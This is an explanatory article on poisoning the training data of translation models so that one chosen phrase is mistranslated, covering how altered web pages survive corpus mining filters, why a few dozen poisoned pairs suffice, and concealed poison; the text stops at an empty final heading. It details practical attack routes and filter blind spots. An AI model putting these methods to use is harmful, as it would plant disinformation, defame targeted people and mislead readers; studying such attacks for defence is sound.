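# Targeted Mistranslation Through Poisoned Training Data

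## What the attack does and how translation systems learn

In targeted mistranslation through poisoned training data, an attacker plants altered sentences in the text from which a machine translation system learns. The trained system then mistranslates one name or phrase the attacker chose and translates everything else as before. *A Targeted Attack on Black-Box Neural Machine Translation with Parallel Data Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the attack on a German-to-English system. The system translated a German sentence asking what the EU is doing to help refugees in Turkey as "What is the EU doing to stop refugees in Turkey?" It also changed "help" to "stop" in a sentence about four million euros of aid for refugees from the Central African Republic. It translated correctly when "refugees" appeared without "help", in a sentence on human rights, and when "help" appeared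 with "immigrants". The mistranslation appeared only where the German words for "help" and "refugees" occurred together. The researchers treated every inflected form of the two words, in either order and with other words between them, as the same phrase.

### How a translation model learns

A neural translation model is a network that estimates the probability of a target sentence y given a source sentence x, or P(y|x) for short. To translate x is to search for the y with the highest probability, as *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) sets out. The network usually has two parts, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that generates the target sentence a word (or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole sentence is therefore a product:

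P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) × P(y₂|y₁, x) × P(y₃|y₁, y₂, x) × …

Each factor depends on the source sentence and on the target words already generated. Training adjusts the network's parameters until the translations in its examples receive high probability. It does not check whether those translations are correct. If the examples pair the German for "help refugees" with "stop refugees", training raises the probability of "stop" just as it would for a correct word.

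The examples come from a parallel corpus, a collection of sentences paired with their translations. Xu and colleagues used about 197,000 pairs from transcripts of talks for their controlled experiments, and 29.6 million pairs for a production-scale system. A corpus of the larger size is far too big to commission from translators, so developers obtain much of the material by bitext mining, in which software searches crawled web pages for sentences that appear to be translations of each other. For many languages, there is little to find. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), which describes Meta's translation system for 1,600 languages, defines a language as low-resource if fewer than a million parallel documents, most of them single sentences, are available to the team. They chose that threshold because translation quality shifts clearly at about that point.

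Monolingual text, which is text in one language only, is easier to find than parallel text, and back-translation turns it into training pairs. To improve a German-to-English system, a developer first trains an English-to-German model on the available parallel text. That model translates a large body of ordinary English into German, and each English sentence is paired with its machine translation. *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) describes the source side of these pairs as synthetic and the target side as genuine human writing. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015) introduced the method to neural translation, and Alastruey and colleagues still call it a standard technique. They apply it mainly to text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *DIETA* (2026) describes an Italian-English model whose developers made more than 350 million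 pairs this way from news and web text. Back-translation helps because the model learns to produce sentences that people really wrote. This also makes it attractive to an attacker, since strangers can write the text that the model learns to produce.

Some developers train a model once, from scratch, on one body of data, but many now work in two stages. Pre-training builds a general model from a very large body of text, and fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set chosen for the task. Different organisations often carry out the two stages, since few can afford the first. Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent example. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3, a general language model, on human translations and on translations that another Google model, Gemini, had made of sentences from a web corpus. They then trained it further by rewarding output that automatic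 quality measures rated highly. Poisoned text could enter such a model's training at more than one point.

The poisoning studies usually measure general quality with BLEU, which scores the word overlap between a system's output and reference translations. BLEU is poor at catching this attack because the false sentence about Turkey shares nine of its ten words with a correct translation. The sentence would also have to be in the test set to affect the score, and "help refugees" never occurred in the 197,000 pairs of talk transcripts. Alastruey and colleagues say that BLEU fails to capture whether a translation is adequate in meaning, and the field has begun to rely on other evaluation methods. *North Small Translate* (2026), from the company Cohere, finds that even newer automatic measures no longer track human judgement well, and uses a large language model to rate adequacy and fluency separately.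 WMT (2026), the field's annual competition, has people evaluate the systems. A careful human or model evaluator could well notice "stop refugees", but only if the test included a sentence about helping refugees.

### Target phrases, toxins and poisoned pairs

The target phrase is the name or phrase that the attacker wants mistranslated. The toxin is the word or words that make its translation false or harmful, such as "stop" in "stop refugees". A clean pair is a training pair that translates the target phrase correctly, and a poisoned pair is one that gives the attacker's false translation. In the refugee example, the two pairs may share the same German sentence and differ by one English word, so the poisoned pair looks like a good translation to anyone who does not compare the German and English closely.

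A toxin can replace part of the correct translation or be added to it. "Stop refugees" is a replacement. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) tested another in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, where the German for "iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee". The toxin there is a harmless but incorrect word. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied additions in *Putting words into the system's mouth*, such as "Albert Einstein" rendered as "reprobate Albert Einstein" and the German word for vaccine rendered as "useless vaccine". Xu and colleagues turned "immigrants" into "illegal immigrants", and also added an invented phishing address to the names of organisations such as Stanford University. Toxins can also be compliments, and the same team added "honest" and "courageous" to "immigrants".

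A replacement contradicts the source, so a check that compares the meaning of the two sentences can in principle find it. With an addition, everything in the source is translated correctly, but the translation contains an extra word. This is harder to flag automatically as an error because translators often add words for legitimate reasons.

### What the attacker wants and knows

The attacker has two goals. The first is for the false translation to appear reliably, even in sentences the attacker has never seen. The second is for all other translations to stay normal, because a visible drop in quality would lead the developer to investigate. Xu and colleagues divide the second goal into a local and a global part. Locally, the system should still correctly translate the toxin and each part of the target phrase when they occur on their own. Globally, translation quality on ordinary test sentences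 should drop little or not at all. They therefore measured BLEU on a general test set, a set of sentences containing the target phrase, and a set containing the toxin.

Studies measure the first goal by the attack success rate, the share of test sentences containing the target phrase whose translation shows the attacker's wording. They count successes differently, so the rates are best compared within a study. Xu and colleagues counted only the exact false phrase, on 256 test sentences for "help refugees" and 5,000 in each of three rounds for "immigrants". Wallace and colleagues also required the exact phrase, but they checked the output by hand on 36 German sentences they wrote themselves, so one sentence moves the rate by almost three percentage points. Wang and colleagues counted any output that contained the toxin, so "reprobate" would count even if the translation applied it to someone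 other than Einstein.

Xu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both assume a black-box attack. The attacker does not know the model's architecture, parameters or training algorithm, and cannot directly edit or add to the training corpus. The attacker does know that developers collect some of their text from the web, and can publish text there. Xu and colleagues used altered news pages to test whether planted sentence pairs survive this collection. One variant of the attack by Wang and colleagues also needs access to a translation system for the reverse direction, which may be a commercial one.

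Xu and colleagues class the attack by Wallace and colleagues as white-box, meaning that it relies on the model's internals. But Wallace and colleagues say they assumed no access to the victim's parameters, because they computed some of their poisoned examples on models they had trained themselves and then tested those examples on newly trained models whose parameters were not used in the calculation. They acknowledge that an attacker on a real system would need some knowledge of its data and architecture.

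*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) finds that outsiders can plant text in language models' pre-training data at practical scale. This bears on how realistic the black-box assumption is for translation systems such as TranslateGemma, which start from language models. The paper also points out that an attacker may know much more than the assumption allows, since the makers of some open models publish their exact data sources and the tools they use to filter them.

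### Why the attack is trigger-free

Papers on the subject commonly call the target phrase a "trigger" and the attack a "backdoor". Both terms also describe attacks in which someone has to tamper with the input. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) altered a pre-trained model so that a film review classifier built on it would respond to nonsense tokens such as "cf". Adding "cf" to one scathing review raised the classifier's confidence that the review was positive from 0.10% to 100%. The token is an inserted trigger, an artificial sign that the attacker must add to the text to set off the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues assume that the attacker uses rare tokens, because a common word would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts and give it away. Such an attack suits someone who controls the input, such as a spammer trying to get past a filter.

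Targeted mistranslation is trigger-free in that nobody adds anything to the input. A user who writes normally about helping refugees sets off the false translation. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) uses the term "semantic" for such backdoor features, which can be present in a sentence that no attacker has modified. Unlike "cf", the phrase has to be one that people write on their own, because the attacker is normally absent when the damage occurs and may never use the system.

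The two kinds of attack differ more in how the model is used than in the model itself. *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) poisoned English-to-German models so that they translated the surname "Brunson" as "Ossis", a colloquial German word for East Germans. The paper added the name to sentences that had not contained it, making the name an inserted trigger. It also collected tweets whose writers had used the name unprompted, where the same backdoor needed no insertion.

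### Who could be harmed

Readers of the translation are the easiest to deceive because they usually can't read the original. Someone who reads "useless vaccine" in a translated article has no reason to suspect the software and will probably attribute the opinion to the author, who is harmed too, having never written it. The attack also defames the person or group it targets in every translated text that mentions them. Xu and colleagues give the example of "incompetent President X". They also mention an attacker who promotes a product by having a "poor" phone translated as a "great" one. Wang and colleagues note that the system's provider may face reputational damage or legal consequences for the mistranslations.

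A provider might also take a long time to suspect an attack, because models mistranslate names even when nobody has tampered with their training data. When professional translators compared TranslateGemma with Gemma 3, the model Google built it from, TranslateGemma did better in most language pairs but worse from Japanese into English. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* attributes the decline to mistranslated names, although other kinds of error became less frequent.

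## How altered web pages become parallel training data

An attacker who can publish web pages but cannot edit the training corpus depends on the developer's software to copy the altered sentences into it. Much of that software is public. In *ParaCrawl*, Bañón, Chen and colleagues describe the pipeline behind a large public corpus that pairs English with 23 EU languages. They built it with Bitextor, a free tool that developers still use.

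### From crawled pages to sentence pairs

Building a parallel corpus starts with finding websites that publish in two languages. Bañón and colleagues found most of theirs through Common Crawl's data on how much text each site has in each language, then crawled the chosen sites themselves. The German-English part of the corpus draws on 67,977 web domains, too many to vet by hand. Software reduces each page to plain text and identifies its language.

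Next, the software looks for pages that are translations of each other. For ParaCrawl, it compared English pages with machine translations of the foreign-language pages, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. An older method, which Bitextor also offers, looks words up in a bilingual dictionary and compares the pages' addresses, links and images. One altered word barely changes the match with either method. The search usually stays within a single website to save computing time, so whoever controls the site supplies both the sentence and its translation.

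The software then splits the matched pages into sentences and matches those too, assuming that both pages follow the same order. Hunalign, one program for this step, relies on a bilingual dictionary. Bleualign translates the foreign sentences into English and measures their word overlap with the sentences on the English page. Vecalign compares sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning and should be similar for a sentence and its translation. All three look for the best match on the page, which can still be a wrong translation.

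Bañón and colleagues deliberately let a lot of bad material through these early steps and leave most of the selection to a final filter. Their German-English pages yielded 5.04 billion raw sentence pairs, of which 36.9 million, less than 1%, survived. Filters usually begin with simple rules, such as discarding pairs in the wrong language or pairs whose lengths or numbers do not match. A classifier then scores the rest. ParaCrawl's classifier, Bicleaner, rates from 0 to 1 how likely two sentences are to be translations of each other, and the released corpus leaves out pairs that score below 0.7. The developers also remove duplicates, so a sentence pair that appears on a thousand pages counts once, but this does not separate genuine translations from altered ones.

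These checks concern a text's language, its form, or how well it corresponds to another text, and none test whether the content is malicious. Xu and colleagues point out that the standard mining tools have no security component to do this.

### Testing the pipeline with poisoned pages

To test whether poisoned sentence pairs on web pages would end up in parallel training data, Xu and colleagues downloaded 48 pairs of German and English news pages about refugees from the UN refugee agency's website. They took genuine translations containing "help refugees" from public parallel corpora, left the German unchanged and changed the English to "stop refugees". This gave them 144 poisoned sentence pairs, 48 each with short, medium and long sentences. Testing one length group at a time, they added one poisoned sentence pair to each pair of pages, at the end of the first, middle or last paragraph.

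They then ran Bitextor on the altered pages, using a bilingual dictionary to match documents and Hunalign to align sentences. They set Bicleaner's threshold to 0.7, which they describe as strict and which ParaCrawl also used for its release. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the unaltered translations.

| Length of the English sentence | Poisoned pairs extracted | Clean pairs extracted |
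|---|---|---|
| Short (3–10 words) | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Medium (20–30 words) | 47.9% | 55.5% |
| Long (50–97 words) | 17.3% | 23.6% |
| Average | 35.2% | 42.3% |

Xu and colleagues describe the poisoned pairs as only 7.1% less likely to be extracted. That figure is a difference in percentage points. Relative to the clean pairs, about a sixth fewer poisoned pairs got through, so the alteration did cost the attacker something. The cost is small if, as in one of their later experiments, 16 poisoned pairs are enough to attack a small system. The pipeline also lost more than half of the clean pairs, which suggests that most of the poisoned pairs it rejected would have failed without the alteration too. The numbers are small. In a group of 48, the gap between poisoned and clean comes to three or four sentences. (Several of the percentages do not correspond to whole sentences out of 48, so they are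 presumably averages over repeated runs.)

The features that Bicleaner used at the time help explain why changing one word lowers the score so little. *Bicleaner AI* (Zaragoza-Bernabeu, Bañón and colleagues, 2022) lists them as matches in a bilingual dictionary, word frequencies, sentence length, the distribution of characters and other rules of thumb. Suppose someone changes "help" to "stop" in an accurate 25-word translation. The other 24 words still match the German as well as before. The length, names, numbers and punctuation are the same, and "stop" is a common word, as "help" is. The pair looks almost as good as the original on these measures because they reflect how much of the sentence corresponds and don't account for how much the changed word matters.

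Xu and colleagues suggest that such changes are especially hard to detect in long sentences, where one word is a smaller part of the whole, but their results do not clearly support this. Among long sentences, 27% fewer poisoned pairs than clean ones got through, compared with 16% among short sentences and 14% among medium ones, though the groups are too small for a firm conclusion.

The experiment also leaves out the first stage of a real attack. The researchers altered the pages offline and never published them, so no crawler had to find them. They think it realistic to assume that a crawler would, since Common Crawl often archives sites where the public can publish pages, but they did not measure how often such pages end up in a parallel corpus. They tested one miner, one language pair and one false translation, the replacement "stop refugees". They did not test whether an addition such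 as "illegal immigrants" would get through the miner. A large crawl might also contain the agency's original pages alongside the altered copies, and a pipeline that removes near-duplicates could then drop either the altered copy or the original.

### Who can alter the sources

Xu and colleagues had to assume that an attacker could get altered content into a dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider with little money and no inside knowledge could do this, and found two ways.

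The first involves datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the content. When a domain's owner stops paying for it and it expires, someone else can register it and choose what later users of the dataset download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2023 an attacker could have gained control of 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images for $60. They registered some expired domains to count the downloads, but served no altered content. Their work has limited bearing on translation because the datasets they examined consist mainly of images, and ParaCrawl's developers publish the extracted text itself, which stays the same if a web page's domain later changes owners.

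The second way is to edit Wikipedia, which is more relevant to translation. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, not on the live site. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but an edit made shortly before a snapshot remains in that snapshot even if someone reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits, without making any themselves, to estimate that well-timed edits could have altered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They call their method conservative, but say that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below these figures.

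Some parallel corpora come from Wikipedia. WikiMatrix, for example, contains sentences matched across Wikipedia's language editions, and it supplied 6.2 million of the German-English pairs that WMT released in 2020. Carlini and colleagues did not test whether an altered sentence would also survive bitext mining.

They consider general web crawls such as Common Crawl harder to protect than either of these, because no trusted earlier copy exists for comparison, no editor is responsible for undoing malicious changes, and legitimate pages change all the time. Still, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. They searched two of the image collections for signs that someone had exploited expired domains and found none.

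### How developers build web corpora now

Published accounts of current pipelines describe many more checks than ParaCrawl had, but still none for malicious content. Filters have improved, however, and some may now catch more altered sentences than Bicleaner did in 2020.

HPLT, a European academic project, provides the clearest view of current practice. In *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues adapted Bitextor to mine 4.5 petabytes of crawls from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. They extracted 1.28 billion raw pairs between English and 50 other languages, and kept 380 million after filtering and removing duplicates. For the next release, described in *HPLT 3.0* (2025), Oepen, Arefev and colleagues added crawls up to 2025 and used Bitextor again to extract about 1.1 billion pairs for 28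 European languages.

HPLT now cleans the pages before it looks for translations. The software removes near-duplicates, pages with signs of machine translation in their code, and documents that score badly for text quality. It also drops websites on two blocklists, one of adult sites and the other mostly of sites with automatically generated lists of phone numbers and addresses. These checks would probably not catch a well-written news page with one false sentence.

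Most of this cleaning is done because crawled text can be poor. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) audited web-crawled multilingual datasets, and Burchell and colleagues cite the audit for problems such as boilerplate, explicit material and text that is not language. Oepen and colleagues had speakers of 23 languages read random samples of HPLT 3.0, averaging 348 documents per language. They estimate that 66% to 75% of the Bosnian documents are in the wrong language, mostly Serbian. Readers also differed in their judgements of quality, with one Czech reader marking 34% of texts as unnatural and another only 1%.

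An inspection like this is unlikely to find poisoned text. The readers looked for pornography, stray page elements, unnatural text and the wrong language, and they read documents in one language only, with no source text for comparison. The samples are also tiny compared with collections of millions of documents, so they would almost certainly miss a few planted pages.

The change to the sentence filter is the most likely to make a difference. Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues replaced Bicleaner's hand-picked features with a neural network that learns to distinguish real translations from damaged ones. For each real pair, they made ten bad ones. Three joined mismatched sentences, three had words missing, and four had some target-side words replaced with words of similar frequency. These replacements resemble the one in "stop refugees". The pairs with missing words may help the filter catch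 additions, because an extra word in the translation looks much like a word missing from the source.

It is uncertain whether this is enough to stop poisoned pairs. The researchers designed the damage to imitate errors in splitting and aligning sentences, and they chose the words at random, whereas an attacker chooses a word that fits. They tested the filter on pairs with the same artificial damage and measured the quality of translation systems trained on its output, but they did not test it on deliberate mistranslations. Their English-German classifier scored 0.898 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. HPLT's second release uses a multilingual version, and the multilingual version that Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues tested scored 0.710 on a mixture of languages.

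Burchell and colleagues report that 80% of their pairs score between 0.8 and 1 on this filter, and take that as evidence of high quality. This is reasonable for the corpus as a whole, but a high score is weak evidence of any one pair's quality. The score estimates how likely two sentences are to be translations of each other, and a poisoned pair is a good translation apart from a word or two.

Some developers mine with sentence embeddings instead, comparing sentences across whole collections without first matching the pages. *xSIM++* (Chen, Heffernan and colleagues, 2023) tests the encoders, the models that produce these embeddings. An encoder has to pick out the correct English translation from a set that includes altered versions of it, some with a different name or number and others with the meaning reversed, such as "in bad shape" for "in good shape". The researchers wanted a harder test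 because encoders were already making no errors on the previous one in many language pairs. Their altered sentences closely resemble an attacker's, but the test is easier than a real attack in one way, because the correct translation is always among the choices, while a poisoned page may contain only the false one.

Newer encoders learn from examples of this sort. In *Omnilingual SONAR*, Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) trained their encoder partly on synthetic sentences that are hard to tell from the true translation. The encoder makes half as many errors as the previous best models when matching translations across 200 languages. Alastruey and colleagues use its similarity scores, among other signals, to judge the quality of their synthetic training pairs. An encoder that reliably separates "good" from "bad" should also be better at separating "help" from "stop", although security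 was not the purpose of the training.

Document-level corpora may retain more altered text. The original ParaCrawl pipeline discards sentences for which it finds no counterpart. *DocHPLT* (2025) adapts that pipeline to keep whole documents, including the unmatched parts, so that models can learn from context. An altered sentence that the original pipeline would have discarded can therefore stay in the document. *DocHPLT* supplies quality scores for the sentence pairs but leaves whoever trains on the corpus to decide what to remove.

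## How altered sentence pairs teach a false translation

Poisoned pairs that survive mining can change how a model translates a single phrase. This is possible because translation models learn rare phrases from few examples, and learn to translate some phrases differently from the individual words in them.

### Making a poisoned pair

As with the altered web pages, Xu and colleagues make each poisoned pair by copying a clean pair and replacing only the correct translation of the target phrase with a false one. Adding the phrase and its false translation to an arbitrary pair can make the sentences incoherent, and a miner's filter might then discard them. Copying a clean pair also keeps the phrase among the words that normally surround it, so the poisoned sentences resemble those that users will later translate.

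This method depends on a supply of clean pairs. In seven public German-English corpora with about 105 million pairs in total, the researchers found 15,296 usable pairs for "immigrants" but only 256 for "help refugees". They left out pairs whose English side already contained the toxin, because a correct translation of a sentence about illegal immigrants would otherwise have counted as a successful attack.

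The researchers kept all 256 pairs containing "help refugees" for testing, so they needed other material for the poisoned pairs. They collected English sentences containing the phrase from monolingual text and translated them into German with a strong translation system, which gave them 4,220 more pairs. Although the German in these poisoned pairs was machine-made, the trained system also produced the false translation for the 256 test sentences, which came from existing parallel corpora.

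### What training does with the false word

Training minimises a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the words of a reference translation low probability. For a single sentence pair, it is the sum

loss = −log P(y₁|x) − log P(y₂|y₁, x) − log P(y₃|y₁, y₂, x) − …

The poisoned translation "What is the EU doing to stop refugees in Turkey?" has the same loss terms as the clean one up to the word "to". The next word is "help" in the clean translation and "stop" in the poisoned one, so the loss on each pair is lower when the model expects that pair's word. The remaining words are the same.

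The correction is larger when the model gave the word a lower probability. The network gives every word in its vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities. With this loss, an example pushes up the score of the word it contains in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that word's probability. It pushes every other word's score down in proportion to that word's own probability. Suppose the model gives "help" a probability of 0.90 and "stop" 0.001. A clean pair then pushes "help" up with a strength of only 0.10. A poisoned pair pushes "stop" up with a strength of 0.999 and "help" down with 0.90. This is partly why a handful of poisoned pairs can matter among hundreds of thousands of others. Xu and colleagues also trained for 30 passes over the data, so the model saw each pair many times.

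A simple calculation shows where these corrections lead. Suppose that n_c clean pairs and n_p poisoned pairs contain the target phrase in otherwise similar sentences, and let q be the probability of the false translation. The loss at the altered word is then −n_p log q − n_c log(1 − q), which is smallest when

q = n_p / (n_p + n_c)

If there are no clean pairs, q is 1 no matter how few poisoned pairs there are. A real network follows this rule only roughly, because it also generalises from related sentences and may not fully learn a rare example. The attack is harder when the training data contains both clean and poisoned pairs for the same phrase, which is called a collision.

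Additions work in much the same way. The poisoned pairs raise the probability of "illegal" at the point where "immigrants" would otherwise come. Once the model has produced "illegal", "immigrants" is a likely next word.

### Why the parts keep their translations

The training loss is a total over the whole corpus, where thousands of other pairs translate the German for "help" correctly. Translating every "help" as "stop" would reduce the loss on the 16 poisoned pairs but raise it far more on those thousands. The network does best on both sets if "stop" becomes likely only where the German words for "help" and "refugees" occur together. A Transformer, the type of network used in most current translation systems, can learn this because its representation of each word depends on the whole sentence. The other words in the poisoned sentences vary, and clean pairs elsewhere translate them correctly,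 so the target phrase is the best available predictor of the false word.

Translation models also need to treat some phrases in ordinary language as single units. *Crossing the Threshold* (Liu, Chaudhary and Neubig, 2023) describes phrases that come out wrong when a model translates the parts separately and joins them. These include idioms and some named entities. Poisoning trains the model to treat "help refugees" as one of these phrases.

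One experiment suggests that exceptions to a translation rule are hard to learn. It used an invented language of ten numbers, each translated by adding 10, with one exception: "0 1" became "12" instead of "10 11". The smallest of three Transformers went abruptly from always getting the exception wrong to always getting it right when it occurred in roughly 10% of the training sentences. Xu and colleagues needed a far smaller share of the training data. With 16 poisoned pairs, or 0.008% of the training set, more than 60% of the test sentences about helping refugees were mistranslated.

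The artificial language probably accounts for much of this gap. Liu and colleagues point out that its perfectly regular rules may bias a model towards translating word by word. Because the language has only ten symbols, "0" and "1" also appear constantly in sentences where the ordinary rule holds, while most words in a real corpus are much rarer. The exception also took less data to learn when a distinctive symbol always came before it, and sentences about refugees contain many such clues.

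*Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (2022) confirms that Transformers lean towards translating idioms word for word in seven European languages. When the models translated an idiom freely, the decoder relied less on the encoder's output than when the same words were used literally. The researchers could also turn a free translation back into a literal one by intervening in the network while it processed the sentence, so a model that has learned an idiom still has the literal translation available. The false translation of a poisoned phrase may coexist with the translations of its parts in the same way, but Xu and colleagues examined only their systems' output, so their results cannot confirm this.

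Their evidence that "stop" stays confined to "help refugees" is mainly example sentences in which the system translates each half of the phrase correctly. Studies of language models have measured this more systematically. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models fine-tuned on data containing a few poisoned examples, which taught them to mention a chosen entity when performing certain tasks. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. Across all settings, the entity appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to unrelated tasks, and never in more than 6.6%.

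The toxin should spread beyond the target phrase more easily when the words in that phrase are rare. If nearly every mention of a surname in the corpus comes from poisoned pairs about one person, the training data contains few clean examples to keep the model from applying the toxin to that person's relatives. This would widen the harm and make the attack easier to notice.

### Which phrases and toxins work

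Xu and colleagues chose ten names of varying frequency and length from the talk transcripts. Five were organisations (Google, Facebook, CNN, Stanford University and the New York Times) and five were people (Aristotle, Shakespeare, Mozart, Albert Einstein and Leonardo da Vinci). The toxin was an invented phishing address for the organisations and the word "fraud" for the people. They used 32 poisoned pairs and 1,000 test sentences for each name, and describe the attack as generally effective on all ten. Because the toxin differed only between organisations and people, the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the kind of name.

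To compare toxins, they kept the target phrase "immigrants" and added one of ten adjectives, again with 32 poisoned pairs for each. Five were favourable ("honest", "efficient", "adaptable", "adventurous" and "courageous") and five unfavourable ("poor", "cheap", "unskilled", "impoverished" and "opportunistic"). Both groups worked about equally well, as one would expect, because the training loss depends on a word's probability and not on whether the word is an insult.

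Rarer toxins tended to work better. The correlation between a toxin's frequency in the training data and its success rate was −0.47 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none), which is too weak to make rarity the "good predictor" that Xu and colleagues call it. It accounts for about 22% of the variation in success, and ten pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least as strong, in either direction, about one time in six. Rarity could plausibly help, though. The word "poor" appears in many contexts in the training data, so a model learns which source words it translates. If most examples of "opportunistic" come from the poisoned pairs, the model learns to associate the word almost entirely with immigrants.

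Nearly all these results are for German-to-English translation. The researchers mention that preliminary French-to-English experiments led to similar conclusions.

### What happens to measured quality

Xu and colleagues tested an attack that added "illegal" to "immigrants". They measured BLEU on their three test sets: general sentences, sentences with the target phrase and sentences with the toxin. They varied the number of poisoned pairs, using either no clean pairs for the phrase or 1,024.

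The general score hardly changed. On the other two sets, BLEU tended to rise as the researchers added poison, though more slowly when the clean pairs were present. They attribute the rise to subject matter, since a system trained on talks improves at sentences about immigration when it sees more of them, even if each translation adds a word with no counterpart in the source.

The experiment's setup probably enlarged the effect. The talk transcripts contained only 33 pairs with the German for "immigrants", and the researchers removed these to control the number of clean pairs. This left the unpoisoned system with no examples of the word. The poisoned system learned "immigrants" and much other news vocabulary from the poisoned pairs, but it also learned to add "illegal". The correct words raise the BLEU score, and the extra word lowers it only slightly.

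The rise could mislead a developer who uses BLEU to decide which data sources to keep. Xu and colleagues warn that a poisoned source might look useful and earn more trust. A large system would probably show no such gain, because it already has enough text on most subjects. Their production-scale system scored 40.7 without poison and between 40.4 and 40.8 with 512 to 8,192 poisoned pairs. Standard tests of language models are no more sensitive, since *PoisonForge* reports changes of less than one percentage point on three common benchmarks.

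### Why the best translator was the most vulnerable

Xu and colleagues trained an LSTM, a ConvS2S network and a Transformer on the talks with between 2 and 8,192 poisoned pairs. The LSTM, an older design, processes a sentence one word at a time and carries a summary forward. ConvS2S combines neighbouring words through stacked layers, and a Transformer can relate any two words directly.

| Network | Parameters | BLEU | Vulnerability |
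|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 61 million | 29.6 | Highest |
| ConvS2S | 187 million | 26.9 | Middle |
| LSTM | 129 million | 25.2 | Lowest |

The Transformer had the highest attack success rate at every number of poisoned pairs. The researchers conclude that networks that learn translations better also learn false ones better. The Transformer was the smallest of the three networks, so size does not explain the ranking. But three networks are too few to tell whether overall quality is the cause. The Transformer's direct links between distant words might by themselves make it easier to learn that "help" and "refugees" together mean something new.

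Later work on language models has looked mainly at the effect of model size, with mixed results. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on sets of 5,000 examples, at most 2% of them poisoned. Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour faster, although the trend was probably reversed in the Gemma 2 series. *PoisonForge* found no consistent relationship with size between 2 and 32 billion parameters. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that a given number of poisoned samples worked about equally well in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

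The size of the effect also depends on when researchers measure it. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, poisoned pre-training data made models of different sizes favour a chosen entity by roughly the same amount. After further training to follow instructions, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of this shift, while the models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%.

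These studies concern chatbots and opinions, so they are only indirect evidence about translation. In the closest translation test, which used Liu and colleagues' number language, larger models were less accurate on the exception. If a false translation behaves the same way, larger models would be harder to poison, which is evidence against a simple rule that they are more vulnerable. It still seems safe to say that better translation quality offers no protection, and that the Transformer, the most vulnerable of the three designs, became the usual one because it translates well.

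### Poison that never names the phrase

The poisoned pairs described so far all contain the target phrase, so a developer who suspects that a model mistranslates "iced coffee" can find them by searching the training data for that phrase. Wallace and colleagues tried to make poison that such a search would miss. They trained a Transformer on 160,239 German-English sentence pairs from talks and compared two kinds of poisoned pairs. The first kind contained the target phrase and its false translation, which the researchers wrote into 50 sentence pairs by hand, while the second avoided the words they wanted the model to confuse.

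With more than 30 poisoned pairs that contained the phrase, the model used "hot coffee" in its translations of all 36 test sentences. Concealed pairs began to work above 50, and their success rate passed 40% at 150, though the researchers reached that number by repeating the same examples. They also tested "beef burger" with the false translation "fish burger".

Even the concealed pairs overlapped with the phrase to some extent. Wallace and colleagues allowed no overlap in their experiments on classifying film reviews and generating text, but for translation they banned only "iced", "hot", "beef" and "fish", leaving "coffee" and "burger" in place. German writes "iced coffee" as one word, "Eiskaffee", which the model processes in fragments. The concealed examples replaced the first fragment and kept the last, producing nonsense such as "abgrabaffee", paired with "home coffee" in English. A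 search for "Eiskaffee" would miss this, but a reader of German would notice it at once.

Such odd sentences come from a nested optimisation. In the inner problem, the developer finds the parameters that minimise the training loss on the clean data plus the poison. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poison so that the model with those parameters gives "hot coffee" a high probability when the source mentions iced coffee. Solving this exactly would require training a complete model for every candidate sentence. Wallace and colleagues instead estimate how one training step on a candidate would change the model, and use the estimate to choose better words one at a time.

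This requires more knowledge than copying a sentence and changing a word, because the attacker needs a stand-in model that resembles the victim's to make the estimate. Wallace and colleagues averaged over several stand-ins so that the poison would not depend on the details of any one. They did not test it on different architectures, arguing that an attacker could guess that a translation system uses a Transformer. That guess is reasonable, but the training data would be harder to guess, and the experiment does not show how well the poison would work if the stand-ins had learned from a different corpus.

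Wallace and colleagues expected translation to be the hardest task to poison, because a source sentence largely determines its translation. Their results only partly support this. Fifty concealed poison examples produced a 49% success rate on reviews mentioning a James Bond film, but the same number had only begun to affect translation. Text generation, however, was harder to poison than translation. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of the generated passages about the iPhone were negative. The comparison is rough because the three tasks used different models and definitions of success.

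### Teaching a model to leave text out

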